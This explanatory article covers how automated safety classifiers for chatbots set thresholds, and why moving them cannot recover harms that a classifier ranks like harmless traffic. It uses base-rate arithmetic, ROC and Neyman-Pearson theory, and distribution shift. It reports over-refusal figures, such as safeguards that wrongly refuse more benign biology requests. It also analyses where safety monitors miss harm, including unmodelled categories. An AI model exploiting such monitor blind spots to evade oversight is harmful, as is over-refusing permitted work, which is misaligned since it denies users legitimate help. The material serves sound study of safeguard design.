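# Why adjusting thresholds does not close the gap between what a safety system was designed to catch and what it meets in deployment

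## How an automated safety system turns inputs into decisions

An automated safety system is a chain of software, rules and people that detects possible harm and acts on it. Chatbot providers use these systems to monitor conversations, and some schools use them to scan people for weapons. The central component is a classifier, a program that scores how strongly an input resembles a defined kind of harm. When the score passes a set value, called the threshold, the system acts.

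OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published enough about its safety checks for an outsider to trace a message through them. Suppose a user writes that a former colleague ruined his life and asks how to find out when that colleague leaves work. The user could be planning an attack, writing a novel, or trying to serve court papers.

### From a written policy to a score

An automated safety system starts with a written policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, prohibits using the company's services for threats and harassment, violence, weapons development, fraud and academic dishonesty, among other things. These rules are about what a person is doing, and software cannot apply them until somebody turns them into harm categories, the kinds of harm that designers have defined and trained the system to recognise.

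OpenAI publishes one such list in full for its moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text and images for other companies' applications. Its thirteen categories cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, each with at least one narrower or more serious variant. "Violence" here means content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". The message about the colleague depicts no injury and makes no threat, so it fits none of the thirteen definitions well, even though the purpose behind it may be exactly what the policy prohibits. Academic dishonesty has no category at all. For an application that relies only on the endpoint, it is a missing category, meaning a kind of harm that occurs in use but that nobody built a score for. ChatGPT itself has more protection. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning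 models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with known prohibited ones) among the tools that monitor ChatGPT's users.

People then gather examples, label each one as inside or outside a category, and train the classifier on them. In its developer notes on the moderation model, OpenAI describes sentence templates that became hateful when the blank was filled with a demographic group and harmless when it was filled with a random object such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an earlier model's area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, without any change to a threshold. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and summarizes how well the scores pick out matching content across all thresholds. The examples are also where distribution mismatch begins, meaning any difference between the inputs people used to build and test a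 system and those it meets in use.

The trained classifier gives our message a score between 0 and 1 for every category. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the company calibrated these scores to reflect the likelihood that content matches the category. With perfect calibration, about 80% of inputs that score 0.8 for violence would match the definition of violence. But content can match the definition without doing harm. The worked example in OpenAI's documentation is a frame from a war film, which correctly scores above 0.8 for violence even though it puts nobody in danger.

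Designers also choose the unit of analysis, which is what the system scores at one time. It can be a message, a conversation, an account or a group of accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that a single message may seem harmless while the pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, is worrying. For the man asking about his colleague, the fifty messages before the question probably contain more information than the question does.

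### What happens above the threshold

OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a yes or no in a field named "flagged", and developers can also set their own cut-offs on the scores. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. It also warns that custom cut-offs may need recalibration because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September 2026, describes two classifiers that run in sequence to screen for biological, chemical and hacking risks. A fast topical classifier first checks whether a conversation touches these subjects. If it does, a "safety reasoner", a language model trained for this job, determines which kind of threat the answer falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. Running the reasoner only on flagged conversations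 saves computing. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, notes that its classifiers must process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) while limiting both the computing they use and enforcement against harmless content. But either step can miss a dangerous conversation. If the topical classifier catches 95% of dangerous conversations and the reasoner catches 95% of those that reach it, together they catch about 90%. Adjusting the reasoner's threshold cannot recover the conversations that the topical classifier missed.

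The response rule determines what happens after a flag. One mild response is a delay. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra check can hold up an answer, which the product then shows or withholds, and that a notice about the check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. Another response is to send the request to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes routing high-risk hacking traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Anthropic introduced similar routing when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and it tells users whenever the switch happens. A stronger response is a warning. If a developer's traffic to GPT-5 repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email, then cuts off access if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

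Possible violence goes through a longer process that involves more people. After automated tools flag an account or conversation, trained reviewers at OpenAI read it in context and can dismiss the flag, escalate it or find an offence that warrants a ban. The reviewer would close our user's case if the earlier messages were chapters of a crime novel, but might escalate it if they contained a grievance and questions about knives. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This is also a threshold, but people apply it using judgement instead of a score. When choosing a penalty, OpenAI considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

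The last step is the appeal. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is roughly one overturned ban for every ten appeals, but this ratio does not measure the system's error rate, because there were fewer than four appeals for every hundred bans and nobody knows how many of the people who didn't appeal had a good case. Appeals can also correct only wrongful blocks, since a dangerous case that the system let through produces no appeal. Some actions cannot be reversed. For example, when OpenAI blocks an individual end user of a developer's application by that user's identifier, it cannot currently lift the block.

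### Why most flags for a rare harm are false

How well such a system works depends on three rates. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful, so it is a property of the inputs rather than the classifier.

Base rates in this field can be tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show indicators of suicide or self-harm and about 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautions that these figures are rough. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The table shows results for a made-up classifier at two thresholds on a million users, assuming that the 0.15%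 who show indicators of suicide or self-harm are the ones truly at risk.

| Per million users | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| At risk, flagged | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| At risk, missed | 150 | 450 |
| Not at risk, flagged | 9,985 | 1,997 |
| Not at risk, left alone | 988,515 | 996,503 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 34% |

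At the lower threshold the classifier finds nine in ten of the people at risk and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others. Most people would call that good. Yet 88% of its flags fall on users who are not at risk, because there are about 666 such users for every one who is, and one per cent of an enormous group outnumbers ninety per cent of a small one. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is

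*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For half the flags to be correct at a 90% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.135%, or one in 740 harmless users. When the harm is rarer, a larger share of the flags is false. If ten users in a million were planning an attack, a classifier with the lower threshold's detection and false positive rates would produce nine correct flags and about 10,000 false ones.

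The two columns show the same classifier at two threshold settings. Each setting is a point on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom traces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which contains every pair of rates that one score can give. The curve starts where the system flags nobody and ends where it flags everybody. Changing the threshold selects a different point on the curve but does not change the curve itself.

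Providers do not always publish both the detection rate and the false positive rate. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that its monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples in a test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The company made the set deliberately hard, using borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and synthetic examples. Experts validated the examples. But the results table omits the false positive rate, so readers cannot use it to work out how many flags would be for harmless researchers.

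SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested GPT-6 Astra for both missed harmful requests and wrongly refused benign ones. OpenAI reports that the model, with its safeguards, refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%, so the false positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. If one biology request in a thousand were harmful and these rates held in ordinary use (test rates often don't), the older model would refuse about 15 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped, and the newer model about 57. The models and their safeguards both differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of moving a threshold. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

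### Who sets the threshold, and by what

The operator sets it: the company that runs the system, or a developer who chooses a cut-off for an application. Decision theory offers a simple rule for the job. Let *p* be the probability that an input is harmful, *M* the cost of missing a harmful one and *F* the cost of acting against a harmless one. Doing nothing costs *pM* on average, and acting costs (1 − *p*)*F*. So the system should act when

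*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.01. If the two are equally bad, it should be 0.5. This rule only works if the score is a true probability of harm. It also requires numbers for how bad a miss (*M*) and a false alarm (*F*) are, which nobody can look up, so in practice operators describe in words how to weigh the two errors.

Anthropic was fairly open about this when it launched Fable 5. It wanted to release the model safely and quickly, so it tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A scientist who gets an answer from a slightly weaker model loses less than one who gets a refusal, so *F* is smaller and a lower threshold makes sense. *F*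 is larger if the user is banned, and much larger if the police visit them.

Reviewers' capacity can determine the threshold before anyone weighs the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms. Across 800 million weekly users, the lower threshold in the table would produce about 9 million flags a week and the higher one about 2.4 million. If each reviewer could read a thousand flagged conversations a week, a generous estimate, the operator would need about 9,000 reviewers at the lower threshold or 2,400 at the higher one. Police forces have the same problem. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that a legal duty to report would lead companies to err on the side of caution and could send police many referrals based on ambiguous signals. Under such a duty, a miss would hurt the company, while much of the harm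 from a false alarm would fall on the police and the user.

Complaints mostly push thresholds toward blocking less, since they come largely from people the system has blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that its strictness would frustrate some users and promised fewer false positives. OpenAI says in *Cybersecurity checks* that it is still calibrating its safeguards and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Customers who need access restored before a seven-day period ends can contact support.

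### Four places where a harmful case is lost

Suppose the man asking about his colleague does mean to attack him. If his message scores 0.58 and the threshold is 0.60, the system does nothing, even though the classifier ranked the message as more suspicious than nearly everything else that day.

A classifier can also give a very low score to a severe case of a harm it was designed to detect. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content that it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated the severity. OpenAI responded by tuning the thresholds, which is reasonable when the score falls just short. But a severe message that scores 0.05 sits among a vast number of harmless ones, and a threshold low enough to block it would block them too.

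In other cases, the system has no category for the harm. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells the chatbot that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The company's initial safeguards prioritized acute self-harm, and it acknowledged that ChatGPT might miss the danger and even reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. The man threatens nobody and does not want to hurt himself, so a low self-harm score could be correct. This is intent-free harm, meaning harm that no user, operator or designer intended.

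The last point at which a safety system can fail is after a correct flag, if people do little or nothing in response. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack in Canada. The classifier had worked, and the decision about what to do next was up to people. Reviewers examined the account and the company banned it, but did not refer it to the police. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had not seen credible and imminent planning that met its threshold for a referral. Whether a referral would have prevented the attack is unknown.

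An operator can repair only some of these four losses by moving a threshold. To repair the others, the operator has to change the score, the list of categories or the response.

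## What moving a threshold changes and what it leaves fixed

Moving a threshold does not change how the classifier ranks inputs. To judge whether a new threshold will help, an operator therefore has to know where the harmful cases are in that ranking and whether a better ranking is possible.

### The best score for one kind of harm

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out which rule misses the fewest cases for a given rate of false alarms. They wrote about statistical hypotheses in general, but the result carries over directly. Let *x* be everything the system can use about an input, such as the text of a message. Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability that a harmless user produces *x*, and *p*₁(*x*) the probability that a case of one specified harm produces it. The likelihood ratio is

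Λ(*x*) = *p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*).

The Neyman-Pearson lemma concerns all rules with a false positive rate of at most *f*. None of them has a higher detection rate than the rule that flags *x* whenever Λ(*x*) > *k*, where *k* is the cut-off that makes the false positive rate equal to *f*. (If many inputs tie at exactly *k*, the rule may have to flag a random fraction of them.)

To prove this, suppose a new rule has the same false positive rate. It must skip some inputs with a ratio above *k* and flag others with a ratio below *k*. Because the false positive rates match, harmless users produce the skipped inputs as often as the newly flagged ones. Harmful cases produce the skipped inputs more often because those inputs have higher ratios, so the new rule detects fewer harmful cases.

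The lemma covers one harm at a time. This made-up table shows how often four kinds of message come from harmless users, people planning violence, and fraudsters.

| Message | Harmless users | Planned violence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a weapon | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| Asks when someone leaves work | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Urgently asks a stranger for money | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Anything else | 96% | 39% | 47% |

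Violence and fraud need different scores. For violence, the likelihood ratios from top to bottom are 40, 10, 1 and 0.4. An operator who accepts false flags on 3% of harmless users should flag the first two kinds of message, which catches 60% of planned violence. That rule catches 3% of fraud, the same as its false positive rate. For fraud, the ratios are 1, 1, 50 and 0.5, and flagging only the urgent requests for money catches half of fraud at a false positive rate of 1%.

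Neyman and Pearson used a diagram of three clusters of dots, one for the hypothesis under test and one for each of two alternatives, to show that the best region for catching the first alternative is not the best for catching the second. But they also found that a single family of rules can be best for all alternatives if every alternative moves a measurement in the same direction, for example by raising its average. A new harm that differs from harmless traffic in the same way as an old one may therefore not need a new score.

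The cost rule for setting a threshold fits into the same framework. With *F* again the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, it amounts to flagging when Λ exceeds

*k* = (*F* / *M*) × (1 − *b*) / *b*,

where *b* is the base rate. If one user in a thousand is planning violence and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, *k* is about 10.1. The system should then flag the mention of a weapon, while the question about leaving work falls just short.

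### Better information can raise the curve

One of Neyman and Pearson's examples shows how a poor score leads to more misses. A tester has five measurements from a population with a known average and wants to detect an increase in spread, with false alarms in 1% of cases. If the spread has doubled, the best score misses the increase 42% of the time. A common alternative, which estimates the average from the five measurements instead of using the known one, misses it 49% of the time. Moving the alternative's cut-off can reduce its misses to 42%, but only by raising false alarms above 1%.

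Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. He called a source an experiment, meaning anything someone observes before deciding. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, for any decision and any losses, a decision-maker with A can achieve every combination of expected losses achievable with B. The central theorem, which *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) restates in modern terms, is that this holds exactly when B is a noisier version of A, meaning that someone with A could imitate B by adding random errors.

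*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when there are only two possibilities, such as harmless and harmful, the comparison between two experiments depends only on their false alarms and misses. Experiment A is then more informative than experiment B if its best ROC curve is at least as high as B's at every false positive rate. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) uses the theorem in this form. If the curves cross, neither experiment is more informative, and the choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

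A whole conversation is more informative than its last message in this sense, because anyone who has the whole conversation can ignore everything before the last message. The gain can be large. Suppose each message in a harmful conversation scores one point higher on average than a harmless message, with a standard deviation of one point. At a false positive rate of 1%, a system that scores one message catches about 9% of harmful conversations, while a system that adds up the scores of nine messages catches 75%. The 75% figure assumes the errors in the nine scores are independent, which is optimistic when the same person wrote all nine messages.

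*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies both results to guardrails, the programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions. For any fixed information, a frontier gives the lowest possible false positive rate at each miss rate. No rule that uses the same information can get below it, even one that combines several classifiers. A more detailed observation either lowers the frontier or leaves it unchanged. The theorem covers a single decision and assumes that the guardrail does not influence what it observes, so it does not cover users who rephrase a blocked request.

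The theorem describes the best possible use of the information, and real classifiers often fall short of it. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens text for fraud, bullying and other harms, in a study commissioned by a software company. The service flagged 92.7% of harmful single messages but 87.7% of harmful conversations, and its false positive rate was three times as high on conversations. The comparison is loose because the conversations were not longer versions of the single messages, but it still shows that more text does not guarantee better decisions.

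Developers can also compute a better score from the same text. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured how many harmful requests a separate monitoring model caught, out of 105 that another model had answered. The table gives the original monitor's results at thresholds with different false positive rates on ordinary chatbot conversations.

| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
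|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 0% | 8% | 24% | 45% | 62% | 68% |

Loosening the threshold to raise the false-flag rate from 1% to 2% caught another 21% of the requests, while raising it from 5% to 10% caught only another 6%. Retrained versions of the monitor caught as many requests at a 1% false-flag rate as the original did at 5% to 10%. Changing the original's threshold could not have reduced false flags that much without catching fewer requests.

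*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested a moderation model called Jev on posts from the social network Bluesky. Giving Jev the five most similar earlier cases along with each post improved both its ranking of the posts and its decisions.

### A harm that scores like harmless traffic

Suppose now that a new harm appears and the classifier gives it the same spread of scores as harmless inputs. Let *f*(*t*) be the false positive rate at threshold *t*. Since the new harm's scores have the same distribution, the same share of the new harm scores above *t*:

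*d*_new(*t*) = *f*(*t*) for every *t*.

On the ROC graph, the new harm's curve is the diagonal from corner to corner, the same as for a system that flags people at random. Separate thresholds for several categories don't help if the new harm has the same joint distribution as harmless inputs across all thirteen scores of a moderation service, because any rule based on those scores flags both equally often. Detection can even be worse than random. Very polite fraudsters might score lower than ordinary annoyed customers, and then the detection rate for fraud would be below the false positive rate.

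The overall detection rate is a weighted average. If category *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of all harm and the system detects a share *d*ᵢ of it, then

*D* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Let *w* be the share of harm that scores like harmless traffic. Even if the system catches all the other harm, *D* cannot exceed 1 − *w*(1 − *f*). Turned around, an operator who wants an overall detection rate of *D* has to accept a false positive rate of at least

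*f* = 1 − (1 − *D*) / *w*.

Suppose half of all harmful inputs belong to a category the system was not designed to catch, and the system scores them the same way it scores harmless inputs. To catch 90% of all harmful inputs, it has to flag at least 80% of that category, even if it catches every other harmful input. A threshold low enough to do that also flags at least 80% of harmless inputs.

A small category of harm that a system misses is hard to notice in its average catch rate. If a system catches 99% of known harm with a false positive rate of 1%, and 5% of all harm scores like harmless traffic, the system still catches 94.1% of harm overall but only 1% of that 5%. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes the same problem in medicine, where a good overall result can hide a kind of case that a model consistently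 gets wrong. Labelling subclasses in advance helps only with those that the person defining the labels has thought of.

### One million conversations

In a hypothetical set of a million conversations, one thousand involve a known harm and score 3 on average. Another thousand involve a new harm and the remaining 998,000 are harmless, and both of these groups score 0 on average. Scores in all three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

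| | Threshold 2 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harms caught, of 1,000 | 841 | 977 | 999 |
| New harms caught, of 1,000 | 23 | 159 | 500 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 22,700 | about 158,300 | 499,000 |
| Share of all harm caught | 43% | 57% | 75% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 catches seven times as many new harms, but it also flags seven times as many harmless conversations. The 136 extra catches come with about 135,600 extra false flags, or 998 for each catch. That is also the number of harmless conversations per new harm in the traffic as a whole, so the ratio is the same at any threshold. Reviewers who ignored the score and opened conversations at random would find new harms at the same rate.

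Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 also catches 136 more known harms, so this step adds 998 false flags for each of them as well. The match is a coincidence of the numbers in the example. Just below a threshold of 2, catching another known harm adds about 223 false flags. Just below 1, it adds about 4,470, because nearly all the known harms already score higher than that.

### When a new harm resembles an old one

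One objection is that new harms rarely look exactly like harmless traffic. A new fraud still involves asking for money, and a new kind of threat probably uses some of the same words as earlier threats.

Network security is a good place to test this, because researchers can remove a whole family of attacks from the training data and check whether a classifier still detects it. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, did this for six families with four types of classifier, each with its threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%. All four caught nearly 100% of attacks from families in their training data. On families missing from the training data, the average detection rates were 76.2%, 40.2%, 25.8% and 22.8%. If the missing families had scored like harmless traffic, the classifiers would have detected only 1% of these attacks. So even the worst classifier,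 which missed more than three in four, detected considerable resemblance between the missing families and the attacks it was trained on.

A classifier detects more of a new attack when the attack resembles those in its training data. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) measured how far the traffic patterns of each attack left out of training were from those of the training data, and found that detection fell little when the patterns were similar. When *Assessing the Impact of a Supervised Classification Filter* (2023) left two attack classes out of the training data, the classifier could not detect either. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also found that classifiers trained on labelled attacks performed significantly worse on new ones. Real harms therefore sometimes reach the limiting case of identical scores.

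The evidence for text is less direct because the figures here describe each model at one setting, so they don't show how many of the missed cases a lower threshold would have caught. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that two dedicated moderation models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, and it warns that such models can miss more outside their documented coverage. One missed item was an exclusionary statement that contained no slur. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested moderation models on categories from Instagram's policies using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model catches most harmful cases and most of its flags are correct. The average score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models that did well on standard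 tests fell below 0.30 on a set of 23 fine-grained categories.

Suppose the new harm in the example slightly resembles the old one and scores 0.5 on average instead of 0. The system then catches 67 new harms at a threshold of 2 and 309 at a threshold of 1. Lowering the threshold still adds about 135,600 false flags, but it catches 242 additional new harms instead of 136. The average number of extra false flags per additional harm caught falls from 998 to about 561.

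The exact price at any threshold comes from the densities of the scores, meaning how thickly each group is packed around a given score. Let *N*₀ and *N*₁ be the numbers of harmless and harmful conversations, and *g*₀(*t*) and *g*₁(*t*) their densities at score *t*. Lowering the threshold by a tiny amount *δ* adds *N*₀*g*₀(*t*)*δ* false flags and *N*₁*g*₁(*t*)*δ* catches, so each further catch costs

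price(*t*) = *N*₀*g*₀(*t*) / (*N*₁*g*₁(*t*)).

For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, where harmless conversations average 0 and harmful ones average *m*, this becomes

price(*t*) = (*N*₀ / *N*₁) × exp(*m*²/2 − *mt*).

When *m* = 0, the exponential equals 1, and each additional catch comes with the same number of additional false flags at every threshold. The table shows how many additional false flags come with one more catch at four thresholds.

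| Threshold | New harm averaging 0 | New harm averaging 0.5 | Known harm averaging 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 998 | 252 | 11 |
| 2 | 998 | 416 | 223 |
| 1 | 998 | 686 | 4,473 |
| 0 | 998 | 1,131 | about 89,800 |

A new harm that slightly resembles the old one is much easier to catch at high thresholds. This advantage disappears as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 0, the slight resemblance makes the new harm harder to catch, because the cases the system still misses are the ones that look least like the old harm.

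Lowering the threshold is worth it as long as there are fewer than *M* / *F* harmless conversations per harmful one at exactly that score, where *M* / *F* is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. This is another form of the earlier rule for weighing misses against false alarms. Because a single threshold catches both harms, the operator should add their densities before calculating this ratio. If the new harm has an average score of 0.5 and a miss of either kind is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 2.17, and the system flags 1.5% of harmless conversations. If a miss is 500 times as bad, the best threshold is about 1.19 and the share flagged is 12%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, they are about 0.2 and 42%.

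If the new harm's scores average 0 instead, lowering the threshold never adds more than 998 false alarms for each extra harmful conversation it catches. An operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should then flag every conversation, which makes the classifier useless. Few operators would do that, but some responses to a flag barely inconvenience harmless users, and for those a very low threshold can make sense even when the score is a poor guide to harm.

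The number of false flags added for each extra harmful item caught can vary a lot within a single system. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that a recent moderation model caught 78.6% of harmful requests when it could flag at most 5% of safe ones, and 88.6% when the limit was 10%. For the chatbot's responses, the detection rate rose from 93.2% to 97.5%. If one item in a thousand were harmful, raising the limit would add about 500 false flags for each extra harmful request caught, and about 1,160 for each extra harmful response. The number is higher for responses because the model was already catching nearly all the harmful ones. It also depends on how common the harm is, so a change in the base rate alone is a good reason to reset a threshold.

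### Look at where the missed cases scored

An operator usually doesn't know the densities, but can compare the scores of harmful cases the system missed with the scores of ordinary harmless inputs. In the example with a threshold of 2, the system misses 159 known harms, and 86% of them score between 1 and 2. It also misses 977 new harms of the kind that averages 0, and 14% of those score between 1 and 2, the same share as for harmless conversations below the threshold. For missed harms of the kind that averages 0.5, the share is 26%.

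If most of the missed cases scored just below the threshold, the threshold is the likely cause. Before lowering it, the operator should count the harmless inputs in the same narrow band of scores, because the lower threshold would flag them too. In a system with several stages, the operator should use the score from the stage that failed to flag the case.

Moving a threshold can sometimes catch more harmful cases without flagging more harmless ones. In Tuzhykov's test, every English case of gambling harm received a higher risk score than every harmless case, so some cut-off on that score would have separated them perfectly. Yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful cases. The fault lay in the rule that turned the score into a recommendation. All the cases were synthetic, and the scores of harmful and harmless messages from real users would probably overlap more.

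Missed cases that are scattered among harmless ones suggest a problem with the score or the categories. The operator can tell which by checking whether any category's definition covers the missed cases. The sleepless driver in OpenAI's example fell outside a self-harm category, so the system lacked a category for him. If a definition does cover the case, as with the severe content that ChatGPT's classifier underestimated, the score is at fault.

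It also helps to ask a knowledgeable person to judge the case from exactly what the classifier received. If the person can't tell either, the system needs more information, and a better score for the same input won't help much. The single question about when a former colleague leaves work is an example.

For suicide risk, the text did contain the information. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) used 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist sorted into four levels of severity. OpenAI's moderation service separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 of 0.860, but its average F1 across the four individual levels was only 0.395 because it put too many posts in the most severe level. A language model given the clinical definition of each level reached 0.562 on the same posts. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and labelled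 the posts, which may have raised the model's score. However, two other psychiatrists who applied the definitions to a sample of 20 posts were never more than one level away from the original labels.

Tuzhykov found another gap that detection rates alone can't explain. The service flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of messages in which a third party reported harm to someone else. The 39 missed reports may have scored just below the threshold, or they may have looked like harmless conversation. The test also left out a setting that the service offers for reports of harm, so missing information may explain some of the misses.

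The operator's diagnosis also depends on where reviewers look for missed cases. Reviewers with limited time tend to look just below the threshold, where they expect to find the most harm. If they look nowhere else, every missed case they find will have scored just below the threshold, and the operator will conclude that the threshold is the problem even if most of the harm is at the bottom of the scale.

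## How inputs in deployment come to differ from those the system was built on

A classifier learns from examples collected at one time and place, then scores inputs from another. Some differences between the examples and the inputs are harmless, and an operator can correct one common kind with a simple calculation. Others make the scores nearly useless at any threshold.

### Four kinds of mismatch

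Suppose the developer of the violence classifier from the earlier table of messages trained it on forum posts, half of them by people planning violence, and a company now runs it on a general chatbot. If the classifier learned its training data perfectly, its scores are the true probabilities of planned violence among the forum posts: 0.98 for a message that mentions a weapon, 0.91 for a question about when someone leaves work, 0.50 for an urgent request for money and 0.29 for anything else.

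For the threshold, what matters is how the odds of harm change between the forum and the chatbot. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. Let *O*(*x*) be the odds that input *x* is harmful in the training data, and *O*′(*x*) the odds in deployment. The ratio

*c*(*x*) = *O*′(*x*) / *O*(*x*)

is the factor by which the same input has become more or less suspicious. If *c*(*x*) is the same for every input, the ranking survives and a new threshold can make up for the change. If it varies, a message that used to rank below another may now belong above it, and no threshold can swap them.

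| Mismatch | What changes | In the example | *c*(*x*) | Does a new threshold repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, but not the probability of harm given *x* | Users paste in whole email threads | 1 for every input | None needed if the scores stay accurate, but often they don't |
| Prior shift | The base rate *b*, but not *p*₀(*x*) or *p*₁(*x*) | One user in a thousand plans violence, instead of half | The same for every input | Yes |
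| Concept shift | The odds of harm given *x*, by different factors for different inputs | The chatbot belongs to a hunting shop | Varies | Only if the ranking survives |
| Absent class | A kind of harm has a share of zero in training and more than zero in deployment | Fraudsters arrive | Varies | Only as far as the new harm scores like an old one |

Once fraud counts as harm, an urgent request for money becomes far more suspicious, while a mention of a weapon is about as suspicious as before. A class of harm missing from the training data therefore resembles concept shift mathematically, but it needs its own row in the table because there is no labelled fraud from which to learn a better score.

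Most deployments bring several of these changes at once, and published results rarely separate them.

### Correcting for a change in the base rate

By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm are the likelihood ratio times the odds before anyone has seen the input:

*O*(*x*) = Λ(*x*) × *b* / (1 − *b*).

Prior shift replaces the base rate *b* with a new one, *b*′, and leaves Λ(*x*) alone. Dividing the new odds by the old ones removes Λ(*x*), so

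*O*′(*x*) = *O*(*x*) × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

Suppose half the training data was harmful, but only one input in a thousand is harmful in deployment. In training, a calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 that an input is harmful. The base odds fall from 1 in training to 1/999 in deployment, so the corrected odds are 9/999, or about 0.009. An input with a score of 0.9 therefore has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful in deployment, compared with 90% in training.

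| Score, from training data that was half harmful | One input in 10 is harmful | One in 100 | One in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

An operator can either correct every score in this way or leave the scores alone and move the threshold. The earlier threshold of 0.01, for a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, would flag every message in the example if applied to the uncorrected scores, since the lowest is 0.29. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the right threshold for the uncorrected scores is about 0.91. The mention of a weapon scores above it and the question about leaving work, at 0.909, falls just below it, as with the likelihood ratios earlier.

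This repair does not reduce accuracy. The detection rate depends only on how harmful cases score, and the false positive rate only on how harmless cases score, so the ROC curve stays the same as the harm gets rarer, although a smaller share of flags are correct.

The operator does have to know *b*′. One way to estimate it uses the share *q* of all inputs that the system flags. Since *q* = *b*′*d* + (1 − *b*′)*f*,

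*b*′ = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

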